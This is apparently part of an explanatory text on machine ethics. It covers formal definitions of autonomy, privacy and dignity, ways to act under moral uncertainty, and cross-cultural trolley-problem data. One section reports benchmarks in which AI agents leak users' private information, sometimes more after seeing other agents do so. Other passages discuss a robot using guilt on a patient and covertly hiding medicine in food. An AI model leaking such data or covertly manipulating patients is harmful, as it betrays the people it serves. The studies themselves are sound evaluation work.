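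Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan, C(a) ⇒ A(a), means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson define when a's plan is consistent with the plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) of another agent, b:

◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and P means "it is physically possible that". ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe something, and □ₐ means that rationality requires a to believe it. So the plans are consistent if a can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. An agent violates someone's autonomy if it adopts a plan that it must regard as inconsistent with that person's ethical plan, unless the person has given informed consent.

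This works well when somebody uses force to help. Suppose a woman decides to cross the street, provided no cars are coming, and a passer-by sees a car she has missed and pulls her back. Her plan applies only if there is no car and his only if there is one, so the plans are consistent, even though she can't cross while he pulls her back. He therefore hasn't violated her autonomy. He would have violated it if he had pulled her back from an empty street. A simple rule against physical force would treat the two cases alike.

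The argument for the principle is weaker than the example. Kim and colleagues argue that if my reasons justify blocking your plan, the same reasons would justify you in blocking mine, so I am deciding not to do what I decide to do. But a chess player can plan to win and accept that her opponent will try to stop her, without contradicting herself. The definition also implies that ordinary competition can violate autonomy. If two people head for the last seat on the bus, their reasons apply together and they can't both sit down, so each violates the other's autonomy. Adding "if nobody gets there first" to both plans could fix this, but then the verdict depends on the wording of the plans, which is also a problem for tests based on Kant's universal law.

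### Consent, confusion and persuasion

In the pill case, Hooker and Kim conclude that telling the supervisor violates nobody's autonomy. The patient would rather the supervisor didn't know, but "a preference is not an action plan", and the report doesn't stop him from doing anything. They then change the case so that the report costs him a privilege, such as going out to the garden. Now a policy of reporting every refusal conflicts with the plans of patients who intend to go out anyway. They solve this by adding consent to the machine's rule:

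consented(b) ∧ ¬tookPill(b) ⇒ report(b)

A patient who understands the policy will plan to use the garden only if he has taken the pill or has never consented to reports. In either case, his reasons and the machine's can't both apply, so there is no conflict.

But patients change their minds. Suppose the patient consented on Monday, but on Friday he skips the pill and heads for the garden. By this reasoning his Friday plan isn't rational, because it leaves out a condition he agreed to, so the machine may report him. The hospital could change the predicate to "consented and has not withdrawn consent", but then the rule would never bind anyone who objected to it. Somebody has to decide which kinds of consent a patient can take back. Obtaining consent properly also takes work that the predicate doesn't show. Hooker and Kim want staff to discuss the policy with patients instead of handing them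 a pile of papers, and say that a patient without realistic alternatives hasn't really consented.

Hooker and Kim hold that behaviour without a coherent rationale isn't action, so interfering with it doesn't violate autonomy. This makes the definition plausible for the confused, feverish patient from the autoformalisation experiment. But they apply the same reasoning to anyone who hasn't formulated a clear rationale. A lucid patient who says "I just don't want it" would lose protection too, whereas English law allows a competent adult to refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none.

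Kim and colleagues also withdraw protection from unethical plans, including any that fail their utility principle. Taken literally, this means a patient may refuse a helpful pill only if he can rationally believe that refusing produces at least as much total well-being as taking it. This makes autonomy depend on a utility calculation, but people usually want autonomy to cover some choices that are bad for them.

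Persuasion is even harder to write rules for. If a robot explains what the pill does and the patient changes his mind, it has blocked nothing, which seems right. But the same is true if it tells him how disappointed his daughter will be. Hooker and Kim list suppressing someone's rational faculties as a violation, so they could object to the second approach. But their formula compares finished plans, and manipulation happens while a person is still forming one, so a programmer would need a separate definition of the kinds of talk that suppress reason.

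The formula also ignores probability. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely. They conclude that braking respects the other driver's autonomy, because it is possible that nobody will crash, "even if this is improbable". By the same reasoning, secretly giving a stranger a drug that kills nine people in ten would respect the stranger's autonomy, since the stranger's plans for tomorrow might still work out. The utility principle would forbid this, but it should also count as a violation of autonomy by definition.

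### Privacy as an appropriate flow of information

The patient who didn't want the supervisor to know may still have a complaint, but it is about privacy. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory called contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy or control. Her paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) lists five things a privacy norm refers to: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. A nurse may tell a doctor in confidence that a patient has HIV, but giving the patient's employer the same information would be inappropriate.

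Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, put part of this theory into temporal logic, which can refer to past and future events. Positive norms describe flows that are allowed, and negative norms describe flows that are not. In simplified form, the requirement is:

send(p, q, m) ∧ contains(m, r, t) → (at least one positive norm allows it) ∧ (no negative norm forbids it)

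Here p sends q a message m containing information of type t about a person r. If a flow must satisfy a positive norm, then a flow that nobody thought of is forbidden by default. This is like requiring R2 to prove that an action is permissible.

The logic suits privacy law well. For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law about financial data, requires a bank to notify customers if it shares their private information with an unaffiliated company. On the reading in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides on this research, the notice can come before or after the sharing:

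share(bank, company, customer) → Once(notify(bank, customer)) ∨ Eventually(notify(bank, customer))

"Once" means at some earlier time and "Eventually" means at some later time. An ordinary list of who may open which file can't express this, because whether the bank complies depends on a separate event. Barth and colleagues found that their language could also express many of the privacy rules in US laws on health records and children's online data, and that they could use standard procedures for temporal logic to answer several questions about compliance.

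Writing the rule this way also exposes a loophole. A bank that has never notified anybody hasn't yet broken the rule, because it could still send the notice later. An auditor would want a deadline, and researchers later added clock times to the logic so that rules can include deadlines.

Besides the logical difficulties, a computer has to establish the facts, and somebody has to supply the norms. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* separates "black-and-white" concepts from "grey" ones. A computer can look up whether a hospital sent a message, but it is harder to establish that the message was sent for treatment. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that the 2006 framework takes norms as an input, and that later researchers have used surveys to find out which information flows people consider appropriate. Surveys help in new settings, such as a care robot's conversations with a patient's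 family, but they measure only what people accept, and people sometimes accept flows they shouldn't.

The rules also depend on recognising what a message reveals. Nissenbaum observes that the norms can fail to cover data with no apparent meaning, such as bare GPS coordinates. A month of coordinates might show that somebody visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday, but a rule about health information wouldn't apply to them unless somebody had written down the connection between the coordinates and health.

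### A guarantee with a number in it

Differential privacy has a more exact definition and a narrower purpose. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a program that adds some randomness to its answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible answers,

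Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε (epsilon) is 0, a person's record does not affect the answer, so the answer contains no information about anybody. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives less protection.

Suppose a hospital asks its nurses whether they have ever given a wrong dose and not reported it. Each nurse secretly flips a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A nurse who has hidden a mistake says yes with probability 3/4 and any other nurse with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40 percent of the nurses say yes, the hospital can estimate that 30 percent have hidden a mistake, because 1/4 + 0.3/2 = 0.4.

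An individual answer reveals much less. If a manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular nurse has hidden a mistake, her yes should raise that to only 25 percent. But the epsilons add up over repeated answers. If she answers the same question five times with fresh coin flips, the ratio can reach 3⁵, or 243, which would remove most of the protection.

Differential privacy doesn't help R2 decide whether to send someone a patient's record. The patient's doctor needs the exact record, and an insurer with no right to it shouldn't get even a noisy version. It also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a study shows that smoking causes a disease, an insurer can charge a known smoker more whether or not he took part. A company can also satisfy differential privacy while collecting far more data than it should, if it publishes only carefully randomised statistics.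 CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2022), a research project's progress report, warns that some organisations use differential privacy to make invasive systems look legitimate.

Contextual integrity addresses these cases, but it can miss leaks from statistics. A hospital might properly publish how many of its staff have HIV. If the number rises from 30 to 31 in the week that one new person joins, the staff can work out that the new person has HIV. No individual record went to the wrong recipient, and only adding noise to the count would have hidden the change. A hospital therefore needs both contextual integrity and added noise.

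### Do language models respect these norms?

Contextual integrity is also a convenient way to test language models. In *CIMemories*, a 2025 test that *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises, models given invented user profiles often disclosed sensitive facts where they shouldn't have. Newer tests use agents, which can read a person's messages and documents and act for them. In one scenario from *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list.

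Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios, and on average the agents leaked something in 67.9 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything the task required in 81 percent of scenarios and leaked in 14 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 97 percent and leaked in 98 percent. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer agents on 936 tasks across applications such as email, calendars and documents. Leak rates ranged from 32.5 percent of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When each agent repeated every task five times, between 4 and 19 percent more of the tasks had at least one leak.

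These percentages don't measure how often agents leak in everyday use, because both teams searched for scenarios that tempt agents to leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already failed. Comparing kinds of data is more informative. On average, the agents leaked 84.7 percent of the protected personal preferences and 76.5 percent of the booking details, but only 17.1 percent of the credit-card information. They seem to have learned that some kinds of data are sensitive everywhere. Contextual integrity also requires them to notice when a harmless fact is going to the wrong person, which is harder.

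Guo and colleagues did not show the agents the privacy rules for each task, so the agents might have leaked less if they had seen them. But *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that current models disclose sensitive information even when they show that they understand privacy boundaries. Separate software can check each message against a written rule before it goes out, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's restraint. The rule also stays the same when other agents misbehave, whereas the language-model agents in *Got a Secret?* (2026) disclosed more after seeing other agents do so.

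Rules protect privacy less well when a reply only hints at a sensitive fact. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models answer routine requests, such as a travel coordinator's questions about a hotel, for users whose records contained a sensitive fact. A second model read each reply and guessed the fact. A reply might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Yet in 16 to 25 percent of cases, the second model's top three guesses included the fact for at least one of five replies, after Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesses it would have got right anyway.

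A filter that blocks messages containing the word "diabetes" would let the hotel message through. A better filter could use another language model to predict what the recipient might guess, but then the guarantee would depend on that model's judgment. The assistant could also ask whether the room has a fridge without saying why, which helps the user and reveals very little.

### Dignity and the list of goals

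Kant also stated his principle as a rule against treating people merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this version into a program. The programmer lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goals of each action, and whether each event is good or bad for each person. The program then uses two definitions:

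- A person is treated as an end if at least one goal of the action is good for them and no goal is bad for them.
- A person is treated as a means if something that affects them helps to cause one of the goals.

An action is permissible if everybody it treats as a means is also treated as an end:

∀p (Means(p) → End(p))

Suppose Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money. The borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he uses her as a means. The goal is bad for her, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the program forbids the borrowing. The program needs no assumptions about what would happen if everyone made false promises, so the argument is much shorter than Olson's. The definition allows an amputation that saves the patient's life, because the operation harms him but its goal is good for him.

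In the trolley problem, the definition permits pulling the lever, because the death of the one person on the side track does nothing to save the other five. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading, under which an action treats everyone it directly affects as a means. That reading forbids pulling the lever. They let the programmer choose between the two readings.

The definition is oddly strict in some cases. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight, he acts impermissibly, although all three of them may be pleased. A taxi passenger has to include the driver's earnings among his goals. This might require a real change of attitude from a person, but a robot only needs a line added to a file, and a company could add "the customer benefits" to every action its robots take. A better test would check whether the goal makes any difference, for example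 by removing the customer's benefit and seeing whether the robot still chooses the same action.

The definition is also too lenient when the agent means well. The robot in the earlier example uses guilt to get its patient to exercise. The patient counts as a means because the guilt affects him and helps to bring about the robot's goal. But he also counts as an end, because the goal is his health, which is good for him, so the program permits the guilt. Many Kantians would disagree, because the patient never had a chance to agree to this treatment.

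Bob is also permitted to walk past Alice while she is drowning, since he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle: among the permissible actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice if his only alternative is to walk past. But the principle counts how many people benefit and not how much, so if he could buy ice cream for two children instead, he would have to do that. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they also can't reproduce Kant's view that a talented person shouldn't waste his gifts.

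### Is it undignified to be judged by a formula?

Some people would object to a machine's verdict even if its definition of dignity were perfect. If a woman is refused a loan or a place in a hospital because of a calculation, she has been treated as a set of attributes, and nobody has considered her as a person. This worry is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated personality profile.

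Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the current European rule, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

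Courts have interpreted this right fairly broadly. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. So a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having another company send the refusal. Earlier that year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts.

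One answer to the objection is that deciding by rule can show people more respect than leaving the decision to someone's discretion. A clerk with complete discretion can refuse someone because of her accent or because it is nearly lunchtime. A public rule gives the same result to everyone with the same relevant facts, and nobody has to please an official. It also lets a rejected applicant argue that the facts are wrong, that the rule doesn't apply to her, or that the rule is unfair. Giving people reasons they can dispute treats them as rational, which is close to what Kant meant by respecting their dignity.

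Another Court of Justice ruling supports part of this answer. In February 2025, the court considered the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is easy to give for a short written rule ("with 200 euros more income, you would have qualified") and much harder for a large neural network, but a formal system with thousands of rules might also fail the court's test.

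The answer meets only part of the objection. A rule treats like cases alike only on the facts it includes, and sometimes the important fact is one nobody anticipated. When the card company's computer blocked Colin Allen's card, he needed someone who could listen to his explanation and lift the block, and more consistency wouldn't have helped him. Being judged by a formula isn't always undignified, but it is when no one with the power to change the decision will listen. The need for such people limits how far a hospital can automate. If patients appeal 1 percent of ten thousand decisions a night, staff have to hear a hundred appeals.

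### Which of the three formalises best?

Privacy can be written as rules, in the form of contextual integrity. Its rules govern the sending of messages, which a computer can record and an auditor can check later, and legislatures have already written many of the norms in detail. Differential privacy is more precise, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by privacy. Both the rules and the language models are weakest on messages that only hint at private information, because somebody has to predict what the recipient will work out.

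Autonomy can partly be written as a rule against interfering with a person's plans. A program can easily check whether two known plans conflict, but a hospital robot seldom knows a patient's reasons, and the rule doesn't cover manipulation. When the robot isn't sure whether it would interfere with a patient's plan, it can at least ask the patient.

Dignity is harder to write as rules than autonomy or privacy. Lindner and Bentzen's program relies on goals that the designer declares, so a designer can easily satisfy it without treating anyone better. Part of dignity is also being heard by someone who might change their mind. No test of the robot's action can provide that, so a hospital can guarantee it only by employing people to listen.

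## Which ethical theory should be formalised when philosophers disagree?

R2 will follow whatever ethical code its hospital gives it, so the hospital needs a way to choose one. It can't just leave the choice to the people who build ethical machines, because they haven't agreed on a theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted 49 papers by the kind of ethical theory behind each system.

| Kind of theory | Entries |
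|---|---|
| Deontology | 15 |
| Consequentialism | 9 |
| Particularism | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| A combination | 12 |
| Left to the user | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper presents two programs. W.D. applies the duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, and Jeremy applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The same team wrote both, so we can't reliably infer a team's beliefs from the program it writes.

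The counts are also somewhat uncertain. The three people who classified the theories, two of them philosophers, still disagreed about four papers after several rounds. A later survey, *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), discusses a self-driving car whose "character" depends on its role, so that an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient may run a red light. It lists this example under both rules and virtues, while the earlier survey counted it as leaving the theory to the user. The later survey gives no totals, but it lists seven examples of work based on virtue ethics and reports that such work has become more common. It also describes consequentialism as perhaps the most popular choice, although deontology came first in the earlier count.

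### What each theory does well in a machine

A builder might choose a theory because it works well in software. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) compares the three main theories in a small world based on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work or play. An agent that works produces more than enough food for the winter, while one that plays has to ask a worker for food or starve. The worker can share its surplus or feast on it.

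A designer who uses rules forbids playing by deleting it from the list of possible actions, which leaves the ant very little to compute. But if the agents want to take turns having the summer off, someone has to describe those situations in advance and write exceptions for them.

A consequentialist ant searches ahead, as a chess program does, and can take future years into account. It also needs a measure of how good each outcome is. If pleasure were the only measure, one could argue for a short, enjoyable life, so Bench-Capon used the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food before enjoyment.

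For virtue ethics, Bench-Capon found hardly any existing systems to copy and designed a new one, which treats virtues as preferences between needs. An agent is selfish, for example, if it puts its own less basic needs above somebody else's more basic ones. An agent weighs arguments for and against each action, and other agents can contribute arguments.

All three ants work in the summer, and all three may refuse to feed a grasshopper that keeps playing. They differ when the grasshopper turns up with a gun, which the designer didn't foresee. The rule-following ant refuses to hand over food and dies, though it did nothing wrong by its own standard. The consequentialist ant also dies, because its model doesn't include guns, and by its own standard it made the wrong choice. The virtuous ant can treat the threat as a new argument and hand over the food. Bench-Capon concludes that rules suit small,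 well-defined systems, consequentialism suits larger well-defined ones, and virtue ethics suits situations that designers can't fully anticipate.

The virtuous ant survives mainly because it can take in new information. A consequentialist program that could add a gun to its model would hand over the food too, so the comparison is better evidence about software designs than about ethical theories. Ease of programming is also a poor reason for choosing an ethical code. In the hospital example, the code whose only rule requires R1 to end a patient's life support is as easy to program as the one whose only rule requires R2 to relieve pain.

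### Does disagreement mean there is no right answer?

Brundage (2014) argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, partly because of the nature of ethics itself. For example, a proof that R2 follows its code doesn't show that the code is right, and nobody can prove that it is right from premises all philosophers accept.

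Brundage also argued that solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough to ensure good results for society. Even if a hospital's care robots treated patients perfectly, the hospital could use them to justify dismissing nurses whom lonely patients like talking to, and another manufacturer could sell robots with no ethics at all. These are good objections to anyone who promises a guarantee, but weaker objections to using R2, because a hospital might reasonably accept less than a guarantee if the alternative is an exhausted nurse. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, by Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, likewise finds good initial reasons for pursuing machine ethics, along with risks that people need to manage.

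Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prove that there is no right answer to formalise, although some critics conclude that it does. Doctors once disagreed about what caused cholera, but it still had a cause. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right either. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that people in large parts of the world once agreed that slavery was acceptable. The comparison with cholera is limited, because observation eventually settled what caused the disease, but it is unclear what could settle a dispute between Kant and Bentham. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are objective moral facts at all.

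In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) prefer to talk about values rather than ethics. Values always belong to somebody, so people then have to state whose values a system has. The hospital still has to choose, but this makes its choice more honest.

Many decisions don't depend on the choice of theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that dilemmas are rare in most kinds of work, where experts and the public largely agree on what decent behaviour is. For example, a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would nearly always want R2 to give the painkiller on time.

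### Can builders leave the choice to somebody else?

Bringsjord and colleagues built a method for enforcing an ethical code and left the choice of code to the hospital's overseers. This is sensible in some ways, because logicians have no special authority on mercy killing and the public can hold the overseers responsible for their choice. But the overseers may disagree as much as philosophers do, and the builders have already made some ethical choices for them, because a formal language limits which codes can be written.

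Some philosophers think that people can face dilemmas in which they do wrong whatever they choose. An overseer who agrees with them can't express that view in standard deontic logic, which rules out conflicting duties. The program for the unmanned aircraft always compares the most serious violations first, so a utilitarian couldn't use it to express the view that enough small harms outweigh one large harm.

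A Markov decision process requires numerical rewards, which is a problem for theories that only rank actions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think Kant's ethics is probably such a theory. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. A programmer who turned Kant's ethics into a reward would have to invent the sizes of the gaps.

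Builders also decide what the machine does when the code gives no answer. R2 stops and waits for a person, and some writers want machines to stay out of any decision people haven't agreed on. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral decision, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done. For example, a patient in severe pain would keep suffering while R2 waited.

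So choosing the formal language is partly an ethical choice. Builders can leave more of that choice to the overseers by using a more expressive language, or by letting them change the logic, as Benzmüller and colleagues do. But expressive logics are generally harder to compute with, so this kind of neutrality makes reasoning somewhat slower. Builders can at least tell the overseers which moral views the chosen language can't express.

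### Looking for common ground

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, instead of trying to identify the one true theory. One way to find them is to look for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. A utilitarian might support a ban on torture because torture causes suffering, a Kantian because it uses a person merely as a means, and a religious believer because it violates something sacred.

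Human rights are the obvious candidate, and governments have already agreed on a version for AI. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is based on human rights and dignity and sets out principles such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight.

A machine can't apply a principle of fairness until somebody specifies how to measure it. In the dispute over COMPAS, the system that predicts reoffending, both sides could have endorsed a principle of fairness, but they measured fairness differently. A formal specification has to contain one measure or the other, so people who agreed on the principle disagree again once somebody formalises it. This may be part of the reason machine ethicists have so far made little use of the AI principles that governments and large organisations publish. Zhong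 and colleagues, who report this limited use, expect researchers to encode such principles directly in the future.

Zhong and colleagues also note that medicine generally has more consensus. A standard list of medical principles has four: respect the patient's autonomy, promote the patient's well-being, avoid harm and treat patients justly. But the list doesn't rank them, so R2 can't use it to decide what to do when a patient refuses a drug that would help him. The law is more precise but leaves a lot out. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that lying is legal in most contexts, yet people would be outraged if a supposedly moral machine lied to them all the time.

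Common ground is more useful when it consists of prohibitions. The UNESCO text states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to them. These prohibitions leave less room for interpretation than "fairness" does, and the last one would stop the hospital from letting R1 decide about life support. A hospital could turn them into constraints and look for another way to handle the choices they leave open.

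### Acting on several theories at once

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which ethical theory is right. A person can be morally uncertain even when she knows all the relevant facts, and she still has to act.

The simplest response, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how people count theories. Suppose Sophie is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Her favourite theory permits the killing. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and she is 30 percent confident in each. Both versions permit the killing, but her favourite theory is now the one that forbids it.

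My Favourite Theory also doesn't account for how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, who has three options and is undecided about whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. The first option is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. Most people would choose the third to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. A robot that had to prove that an act is permissible under one of the two views would never choose it, because it is wrong under both.

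MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where possible. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. The method multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, and adds up the results. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki implemented this calculation in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, using models based on three ethical theories.

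Suppose a confused patient keeps refusing his heart medicine, and R2 could hide it in his food. The hospital's ethics committee has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory, on which hiding the medicine is worth +10. It has a credence of 0.4 in a theory of rights, on which hiding it is worth −20. Leaving the food alone is worth 0 on both theories. The expected value of hiding the medicine is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2

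so R2 should leave the food alone. Now suppose somebody halves every number in the theory of rights:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 6 − 4 = +2

R2 should now hide the medicine, even though nobody has changed their mind about rights. Halving all of a theory's numbers is like measuring a distance in different units. Every option keeps its place in the theory's ranking, and a gap that was twice as large as another is still twice as large. Nothing within the theory makes −20 more accurate than −10.

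To set the scale, the committee would have to compare the two theories directly. A theory of rights might forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. It is hard to see what could make the stakes higher under one theory than the other.

One might try to match the scales at a point where two theories agree, but this can fail even for closely related theories. Prioritarians, for example, value well-being like utilitarians but give extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so saving one life could serve as a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this with a version of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's lifetime well-being, counted here in years. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 =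 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so the exchange rate is 9 to 1. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 73 − 64 = 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate is more than 16 to 1.

MacAskill and colleagues still think that people can often compare theories meaningfully. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, mention that a common scale could be worked out from the judgments of human experts. That would give a program numbers to use, but the experts might not agree on them.

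### Giving each theory a vote

If the theories have no common scale, a program can treat them as voters and weight each vote by the credence in the theory. The voting method matters a great deal. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories are equally likely and there are three options. The Borda rule uses only the rankings and gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Another method, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, rescales each theory's numbers so that every theory gives its best option the same score (here 10) and its worst option the same score (here 0).

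| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average of the original numbers | Average Borda points | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 5 |

With the original numbers, C wins only because Theory 2's happen to be bigger. The Borda rule produces a tie because it doesn't account for B being nearly the best option on both theories. Rescaling makes B win, which looks like the right compromise.

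MacAskill and colleagues argue that a different kind of rescaling, called variance voting, is the best way to give theories an equal say. The program subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then multiplies each rescaled score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option. This also picks B.

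But when there are only two options, this rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. R2 would then always follow the theory with more credence, so it would hide the medicine even if hiding it scored −2,000 on the theory of rights. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by calculating the spread over all the situations a machine is likely to face, so that some choices can matter more than others. But whether R2 should hide the medicine then depends partly on what other situations it is likely to face.

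Ecoffet and Lehman tried two voting methods on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In one, which they call Nash voting, each theory has a limited budget of votes, and a separate learner casts them to get the best result by that theory's standard. With a single trolley, the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track, because both learners used all their votes. When a second trolley followed and the number of people it would threaten was unknown, the learners began to save votes for cases where more was at stake.

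In another problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or divert the trolley towards two people. Pushing the man was best under the utilitarian theory, doing nothing was best under the deontological one, and diverting the trolley was a compromise. The agent essentially never chose the compromise under Nash voting, but it did under variance voting when its credences in the two theories were fairly close.

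But adding an option that both theories reject can change the result of variance voting. Suppose ten people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6. If the program rescales within this single decision, it diverts the trolley. Now add a button that harms 300 people. Pressing it is by far the worst option on both theories, but if the program uses Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, it now lets the trolley hit the ten. The button widens the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost disappears. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiments, while the button didn't affect Nash voting.

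They could delete the button from this example, but they don't know how to do the same in more complicated cases. A complete solution may not exist. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no voting rule without an element of chance can meet all of these conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the rule doesn't choose the worse one.
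- Adding an option doesn't make the rule switch between two of the old ones.

Voting makes up for the lack of a common scale between theories, but it risks bad results when a robot makes many decisions in a row. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that My Favourite Theory, the Borda rule and variance voting can all recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the decision-maker takes seriously. Somebody also has to decide how much credence each theory gets. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, so people who disagree about the theories would still disagree about the credences.

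The hospital can at least check when the scale matters. In the medicine example, R2 should leave the food alone unless somebody shrinks the numbers in the theory of rights by more than a quarter. When a verdict changes that easily, R2 has good reason to ask a person, although the patient goes without his medicine while R2 waits for an answer. If the verdict on another act stayed the same even when the committee multiplied or divided one theory's numbers by ten, the committee could reasonably let R2 go ahead.

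## What should the machine do when cultures judge differently?

A company that sells R2 in forty countries can't take its ethical code from one hospital's committee. Committees in Osaka, Lagos and Lima might each reach agreement and still give the robot different instructions. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much moral judgments differ between countries, which researchers have mostly measured by asking people about dilemmas involving runaway vehicles.

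### Forty million decisions about a self-driving car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of measurements, collected through an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Players saw two possible outcomes, each of which killed one group and spared another, and chose the one they preferred. The dilemmas came in sets of 13 and varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

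Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so players chose the young roughly three times out of four. People disagreed a good deal within countries as well as between them.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared less about sparing humans over pets, and strongly favoured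 women and fit people. Respondents in all three clusters gave similar weight to sparing people crossing legally.

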